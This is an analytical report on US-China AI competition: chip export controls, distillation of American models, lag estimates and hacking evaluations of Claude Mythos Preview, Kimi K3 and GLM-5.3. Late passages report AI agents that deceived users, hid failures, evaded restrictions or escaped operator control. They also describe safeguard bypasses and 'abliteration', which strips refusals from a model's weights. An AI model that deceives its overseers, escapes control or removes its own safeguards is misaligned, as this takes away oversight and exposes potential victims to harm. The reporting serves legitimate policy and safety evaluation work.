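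The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators catch 10% of it, the total is eight times as large as if they catch 80%. Trade records give some independent support for a large figure. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

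### Rental abroad

Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The business grew out of a gap in American rules. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

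Some Chinese developers depend on rented compute far more than others. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centers, while other developers train at home on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. China's share of the compute in use is therefore higher than the 9% or 10% it has at home, perhaps by several percentage points.

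### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

A year after the October 2022 controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the latter in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Its stated aim was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

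The Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 BIS started to require licenses for H20 sales to China, which in practice stopped them. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The outgoing Biden administration had published the rule in January, and it would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world.

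The H20 ban lasted until July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of vital industrial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Beijing then warned Chinese companies against buying the H20, citing security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter it reported that August.

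In January 2026, Washington also approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the sales could not reduce the supply for American customers. Beijing again discouraged purchases.

In November 2026 BIS turned to renting. Its new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", applies to data centers anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need a license for chips that they know will go to a data center giving a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get a chip's score in these units, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000:

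12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750.

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330, but is counting newer, faster Nvidia chips. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take nearly eight months on 750 H100s, so a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for experiments and smaller models, but not for a frontier training run.

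The rule also covers foreign companies that use the chips to train models for Chinese customers, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Otherwise a Chinese developer could hire someone else to do the training. Chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, because BIS considers smuggling through those countries more likely. The rule exempts some American companies and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case.

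The rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing services fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau had also backed a bill, passed by the House in January 2026, that would give it authority over these services. BIS now says that the October 2023 rule already banned these rentals, which the companies that built data centers for them probably did not expect.

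### Whether the controls widen the lead or speed up Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of the controls can point to how much a single large sale would add to China's computing power. Three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Chips are also scarce in the United States. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centers. If so, many chips sold to China would come out of American supply.

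The shortage has also delayed Chinese models. DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which could push its next flagship, Kimi K4, to mid-2027.

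Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources said the rental rule could push the release into 2027. But the rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain much of a delay that had already happened. The same source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation.

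Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* made a version of this argument in August 2025, citing Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a good model that ran on only eight H20s. This is weak evidence because the chips were American, and eight were enough to run the finished model but nowhere near enough to train it. Geopolitechs reported that a Huawei executive announced that same month that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. A year later, however, Huawei was making less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

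The critics have better evidence from software. Nvidia's tools are good partly because the best AI developers use them constantly and report problems. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips now do the same for Huawei. Epoch thinks this could make Huawei's Ascend chips better than their specifications suggest, although the process has hardly begun. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Meituan, a food delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, large training runs on Chinese hardware are already possible, though a parameter count doesn't show whether the model is any good.

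China's leading memory maker, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 a month in 2028.

It is harder to show that selling more Nvidia chips would slow any of this down. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, argues that Beijing would protect a market for Chinese chips whatever the United States did. Beijing discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them, which supports this argument. The Institute also argues that limits on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from producing enough chips for its customers. A ban on Nvidia sales may give Huawei more customers, but Huawei can't supply them without memory and better factories, and the controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment restrict both.

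The controls are therefore very likely to keep China short of compute through 2028, and the limits on equipment and memory will probably have the most lasting effect. China's access to compute after that is less certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but will train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is many times its current output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

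The controls' effect on the lead is much less clear. China's share of the world's chips has shrunk, but its best models still narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026. Chinese developers might well have been closer without the controls, but the lag evidently doesn't grow in fixed proportion to the shortage of compute.

### Concentration inside the United States

According to Epoch AI, five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google has the largest share. At the end of 2025 it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and more than four times what all Chinese companies owned together, excluding smuggled chips. Chips that Google designs itself made up nearly 4 million of those H100-equivalents. The 71% measures who owns the compute, while the 72% of chips that went to the United States measures where chips are located. The two differ because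 American companies own data centers in many countries and foreign companies own some in America.

The US also spends far more on computing power than China, as one would expect from its roughly tenfold lead in AI revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch estimates that everything running at Horinger, in China, in August cost $6.4 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, the older of xAI's large data centers in Memphis.

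That deal means Anthropic depends on a direct competitor for some of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent nearly all of their compute, so the few companies they rent from could slow either of them down by refusing to renew a contract.

AI compute may also become concentrated at OpenAI and Anthropic. They used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share is growing. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20% share, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that growth like this can last. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make new chips.

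## How a follower keeps up with less computing power

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute but is only months behind the United States, largely because compute grows so fast that a developer with a small fraction of the leader's chips can soon match the compute the leader had a year ago. Chinese developers also benefit from work that American companies have already done. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to reduce wind resistance.

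### Turning a compute gap into months

A developer can improve its models by using more chips or by finding better training methods. Effective compute combines the two. If a company doubles its chips and finds a method that gets the same result with half the operations, its effective compute rises fourfold.

Suppose that the leader always has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that each side's effective compute grows g-fold a year. After T years the follower's has grown by a factor of gᵀ. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵀ = R, so

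lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g).

With R = 16 and g = 15, the lag is

2.77 / 2.71 ≈ 1.02 years,

or a little over 12 months.

The 15 is only an illustration. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, so 15-fold growth would also require methods to become about three and a half times as efficient each year. The formula assumes that capability depends on effective compute alone, that both sides grow at the same rate, and that they learn of new methods at the same time. Other values give these lags in months:

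| Leader's advantage (R) | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| 16 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 34 | 20 | 16 |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage only doubles the lag, because the logarithm of 100 is twice the logarithm of 10.

The right value of R is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold American advantage and expects China to be three to six months behind. It points out that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. A national ratio can therefore be misleading, because one Chinese company might put most of its chips into a single model while an American rival divides a larger supply among several.

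### The Institute for Progress estimate

ChinaTalk considers a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP) the best work so far on how much China gains from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If capabilities grow with compute as they have in the past, that ratio alone should put China about 13 months behind. In the formula above, that lag corresponds to growth of about 13-fold a year.

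IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average seven-month lag Epoch AI measured. Halving the lag equals cutting R from 16 to its square root, 4, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 6.5-month figure rests on thin evidence. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, and ChinaTalk, which gives no margin of error, calls such evidence scarce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one DeepSeek experiment in which a small model learned from 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because the model was small and DeepSeek owned both models, this large gain is weak evidence of how much a very large Chinese model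 gains from Claude, whose owner is trying to stop such distillation.

Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the newspaper that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. A separate IFP report from August 2026 cites "a US industry estimate" that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. Anthropic claims that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The American companies know the most about how their models are distilled, but they would also gain commercially from a crackdown.

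The compute ratio may matter even more than the calibration. IFP's August report puts the American advantage at about tenfold, while the study used 16. With R = 10 and g = 15, the expected lag is about ten months, only three more than the measured average. With R = 5 it is seven months, the same as the measured average, which leaves no difference to attribute to drafting. The study compared developers with developers, which seems the better approach, so drafting probably does close part of the gap. But an estimate that it saves three months is about as defensible as an estimate of six.

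### How distillation saves compute

The term originally had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities by minimizing

−Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "happy" 60% and "glad" 30%. The student learns that both words fit and how well each one does. An outside customer usually sees only the word that the teacher chose, so the student minimizes −ln q(v) for that word alone. It learns less from each token, and the developer needs more text to make up for it.

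Even so, the text is valuable because it took so much compute to produce. American developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, the developer has to run about a hundred attempts to get one good solution. A company that distills a stronger model can get one from a single request. According to Hindustan Times, American companies use more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so there is now far more of this compute-heavy work to copy.

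Distillation still requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the compute available for training. IFP adds that a student gains less if it is much smaller than its teacher. Chip controls therefore also limit what a Chinese company can learn from the outputs it collects.

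Distillation is common and often legitimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller models. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers make custom versions of its models. The dispute is about companies that violate a provider's terms by collecting outputs at great scale to build a competing model.

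### What the American companies say they found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, and that all three US companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service.

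The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone over about three months, and more than 180 million to five Chinese companies over five months. The five-company total is 225 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection, and the counts don't show how many exchanges improved a model.

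The American government went further than the companies that same month, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The scale of the copying is easier to establish than its importance, because judging its importance requires evidence about what these companies' models would have been like without it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models.

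Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. When the US Commerce Department raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) notes in its account of the dispute that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for American chip controls.

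Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industry. Much of this work produces small, cheap models for tasks such as manufacturing, which Beijing encourages. The review confirms that distillation is widespread, but small factory models tell us little about how Kimi K3 came close to the frontier.

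The strongest Chinese evidence that distillation helps followers keep up comes from ByteDance. In July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distill other companies' models and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says The Information, a technology news site, attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang thought copying would never let China overtake. Whatever his motive, Zhang had little reason to exaggerate how much the ban hurt his own company.

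### What the countermeasures achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is more useful to a distiller than the final answer. They also use classifiers, programs that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude detects distillation and refuses to answer. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

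Anthropic's September figures work out to about 36 million messages a month. A 90% cut would leave 3.6 million, while a 99% cut would leave only 360,000. Even a few million a month is a lot of training data if a company chooses its questions well. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it knows about, and it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects best against distillation when the reasoning is most of what a distiller wants, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is one number. It protects coding less well, because a model working on a customer's software has to show its changes and the commands it runs, and the customer can test whether the finished program works. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most in coding and have come closest to American companies there. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model reconstructed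 plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically.

If the safeguards hold, the lag should grow slowly, because Chinese developers keep what their models have already learned. Even a follower that made no progress would fall only one month further behind each month. A gap of ten months or more in late 2027 would be good evidence for IFP's estimate, although the new limits on rented chips would make it harder to tell what caused the gap.

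### Published methods, training data, staff and theft

A follower learns a lot just from seeing that something works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. They knew the approach was worth trying and could skip many of the experiments that had led to it.

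The lag formula assumes that both sides learn of new methods at once. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year and reach the follower six months late, the leader's effective advantage grows by a factor of √3.5, or about 1.9, which raises the lag from 12 months to about 15. On these assumptions, if China were cut off from American ideas as well as American outputs, it would be further behind than the 13 months in IFP's study.

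Training data get cheaper over time. For reinforcement learning, developers buy environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks, such as fixing a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. American companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely months later at much lower prices, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese company can get similar training for less by waiting. The House Homeland Security Committee, investigating jointly with the House's China committee, also found that American firms help supply the data that train Chinese models.

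Methods also spread through people, and Epoch includes job changes and gossip among the ways this happens. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list researchers who return to China among the sources of China's American-derived capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, China educated over 50% of leading AI researchers worldwide as undergraduates, and more of them now stay there to work. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many months staff movement takes off China's lag. Talent is only partly a way of benefiting from American work, because Chinese researchers who never leave add to China's homegrown ability.

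Stealing a model's weights would reduce the lag most suddenly. The thief would get the whole model without having to train a student, so the lag could fall to almost nothing overnight. IFP therefore wants the government to develop security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. The thief would still need chips to run the model. The weights alone also don't show how to build the next model, so the thief would fall behind again unless it also stole the methods or repeated the theft.

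### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

The main rival explanation is that Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips, and they have made important advances in this. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention reduces the memory a model needs by compressing its record of earlier text. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store numbers in 4 bits, a quarter of the space of the common 16-bit format. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that such savings are much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity, though American companies pursue them too.

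Without distillation, however, Chinese developers could close the gap in IFP's study only by getting about four times as much from each unit of compute as American developers, and keeping that advantage year after year. That seems unlikely. American companies can adopt the many methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, and can run far more experiments. According to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect developers who are short of compute to find better methods faster than those who have plenty. And much of the saving from 4-bit storage comes when a finished model answers users, which makes the model cheaper to run but no more capable.

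The explanations are hard to separate in the case of DeepSeek's R1. The model narrowed the gap in January 2025, and that May RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but the gap widened again. Epoch treats the quick spread of reasoning models as an example of ideas spreading between companies, while the American security agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models to train R1. Both could be right, and DeepSeek's own ingenuity could also have contributed.

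The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. This argument is weak because the lag formula also gives a steady lag without distillation, as long as the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same. ByteDance's experience and the volume of copying are better evidence. Chinese efficiency probably explains part of why the gap is small, but drafting and fast growth in compute together explain more.

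### Why catching up is easier than overtaking

If learning from the leader's models helps this much, the measured lag doesn't show how soon China could take the lead. A Chinese company that needs seven months to match an American model can query and learn from that model for much of that time. Once it reached the frontier, it would have no stronger model to copy and would have to run the failed experiments itself, with far less compute than its rivals. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't pass it while holding the rope.

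Zhang apparently reached the same conclusion about ByteDance, which can accept weaker models while it builds up its own research. The start-ups will find distillation harder to give up because they need to impress investors, even if it keeps them in second place.

A faster American pace doesn't always lengthen the lead either. If American companies speed up by adding chips that China can't get, R rises and so does the lag. If they speed up through methods that soon spread, g rises for both sides and the lag in months shrinks. With R at 16, doubling g from 15 to 30 cuts the lag from 12 months to 10. Faster progress also gives Chinese developers stronger models to learn from, if American companies release them. A company that kept its best model for internal research would give outsiders much less to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore consider the current lag less important than how the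 gap would change if American companies slowed down.

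## When dangerous capabilities reach each side

Because Chinese models trail American ones by several months, a dangerous capability normally has two important dates: the day a developer in the leading country gets it, and the later day a developer in the rival country does. The sole-possession period is the time between them, when only one side has the capability:

sole-possession period = rival's date − leader's date.

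While only the leader has a dangerous capability, it could misuse its advantage. Its government might, for example, break into the rival's networks with tools the rival can't yet match. The leader is also more exposed to accidents, because its engineers are the first to run systems this strong and nobody knows yet how they fail. Once the rival has the capability too, the leader's advantage shrinks, but more organizations can misuse or mishandle the capability, including criminals if the rival publishes its model's weights.

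The recorded accidents so far fit this pattern. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which AI agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies have, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Chinese companies may also disclose less than American ones.

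### Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Hacking is the best-documented case because the same government testers have run American and Chinese models through the same simulated attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the counterpart of CAISI, built the simulation, a mock corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

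Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was the second, succeeding in two of ten, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Anthropic was therefore the only company with this ability for a few weeks at most, much less time than the United States was the only country with it.

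Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, had reached step 11 on average. Measured by first success, the US alone had this capability for 100 days, from April 7 to July 16. The period is nearly five months if counted from the day Anthropic's employees got Mythos, but Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it.

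K3 looks further behind when one counts how often a model succeeds and how far it usually gets:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | Best American models tested by July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | February | April | July | |
| Complete attacks | none | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Average steps, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | 17 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate of 30% will manage one success or none in about 15% of such tests, so Mythos Preview's three successes and K3's one don't by themselves prove that K3 was worse. The average number of steps completed uses more of the evidence. On that measure, K3 was behind Mythos Preview and only slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, an American model about five months older that never completed the attack.

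The testers also used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target machine run any program. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the easier stages, and scored 32% overall to GLM-5.2's 24%.

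The figures of 28.5 steps and 20 flaws are for the leading models in July, when American developers had already surpassed the original Mythos Preview. They show how much Chinese models still could not do that month, but not how long China took to match what Anthropic had in April.

### Why reliability matters

Whether the sole-possession period ended in July depends on how much an attacker loses by failing. If a model succeeds with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

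1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At K3's success rate of one in ten, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with seven at Mythos Preview's rate of three in ten. AISI calculates that a full run by Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at list prices. At that price, 22 attempts would cost less than $2,000, so K3 would be nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview against a victim who never notices the failed attempts.

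Most large organizations would notice such an attack, but the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path its builders deliberately left open. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude the same about K3. A bank's security staff would probably shut out a model that failed nine times before it succeeded. The three-month figure is more relevant to a small clinic with no security staff, and the period was longer for the bank.

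Independence is also a generous assumption, since a model that gets stuck at one step may get stuck there every time. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security research company Irregular found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks, where it kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches. But on Irregular's hardest set of tasks, K3 made progress without any verified successes.

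By then American models again had a dangerous capability that Chinese models lacked. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The joint assessment of K3 gives no result for that simulation.

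### K3's safeguards and the effect of open release

In the UK AISI and CAISI tests, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive operations, so the testers didn't need to bypass them. They had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to measure what those models could do, but the public versions have them on. A comparison of raw ability therefore understates how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from K3 than from the public American models.

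Better safeguards would have helped only until July 27, when Moonshot published the weights. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and repair weaknesses as people find them. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's machine. The developer can still train a model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse that training, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI makes the same point about GLM-5.2, whose safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

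Open release therefore leaves little time between the date a rival gets a capability and the date everyone else does. For K3, the gap was 11 days. Anthropic had instead given Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Finding a flaw is quicker than getting every hospital to install the fix, so much of the repair work could still have been unfinished when K3's weights came out.

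At 4 bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s. A teenager with a gaming computer couldn't run it, but a criminal group could by renting a server for a day.

Defenders gain from open release too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and check its software without sending the code to anyone. But it has to find and fix flaws in that software before an attacker finds one, and many of the organizations most at risk have nobody to do this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track, which makes it harder to warn users when a model turns out to have a problem.

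Some people doubt the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the objection that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a reason to distrust the more dramatic predictions about Mythos, but it is weaker evidence about open models, because OpenAI controls access to GPT-5.5 and can block people who misuse it.

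### Chinese models since K3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after K3. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

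In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance. By this measure, China matched the April version of Mythos a little over four months after it was announced. It hadn't matched the best American models, which had achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the flaws in July, although the two teams that ran these tests may have set up the benchmark differently.

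Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so Anthropic's figures need some outside support. The Straits Times reports that CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, about four months behind the leading American models. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once and refused nothing. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical set.

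GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly a rival can reach a dangerous capability. According to its release notes, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu built the model on the same base model as GLM-5.2, from June, and got every improvement from post-training. Zhipu also reports in the notes that hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. A shortage of chips for pretraining would not have prevented this jump, and outsiders watching for a big new training run would have missed it.

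The two-week delay did little to keep GLM-5.3's protections in place. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less but could still do most of its normal work. They used "abliteration", which finds the pattern inside a model that leads to refusals and removes it from the weights. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, they combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, using 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work.

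On easier tasks, the period when only one side has a dangerous capability may already be over. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in purpose-built web applications and had seven models look for them in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of the Google, xAI and OpenAI models in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest American model. The company didn't test any Anthropic models. Each application had only 14 flaws, so first and third place were about one flaw apart.

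Moonshot has since tried to keep some of its models' hacking ability from the public. It removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody outside the company has checked these numbers and that K3.1 Pro still beat K3. In October, China also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. If Chinese developers keep their strongest hacking models private, criminals will get them later, but American officials will also find it harder to know when China has them.

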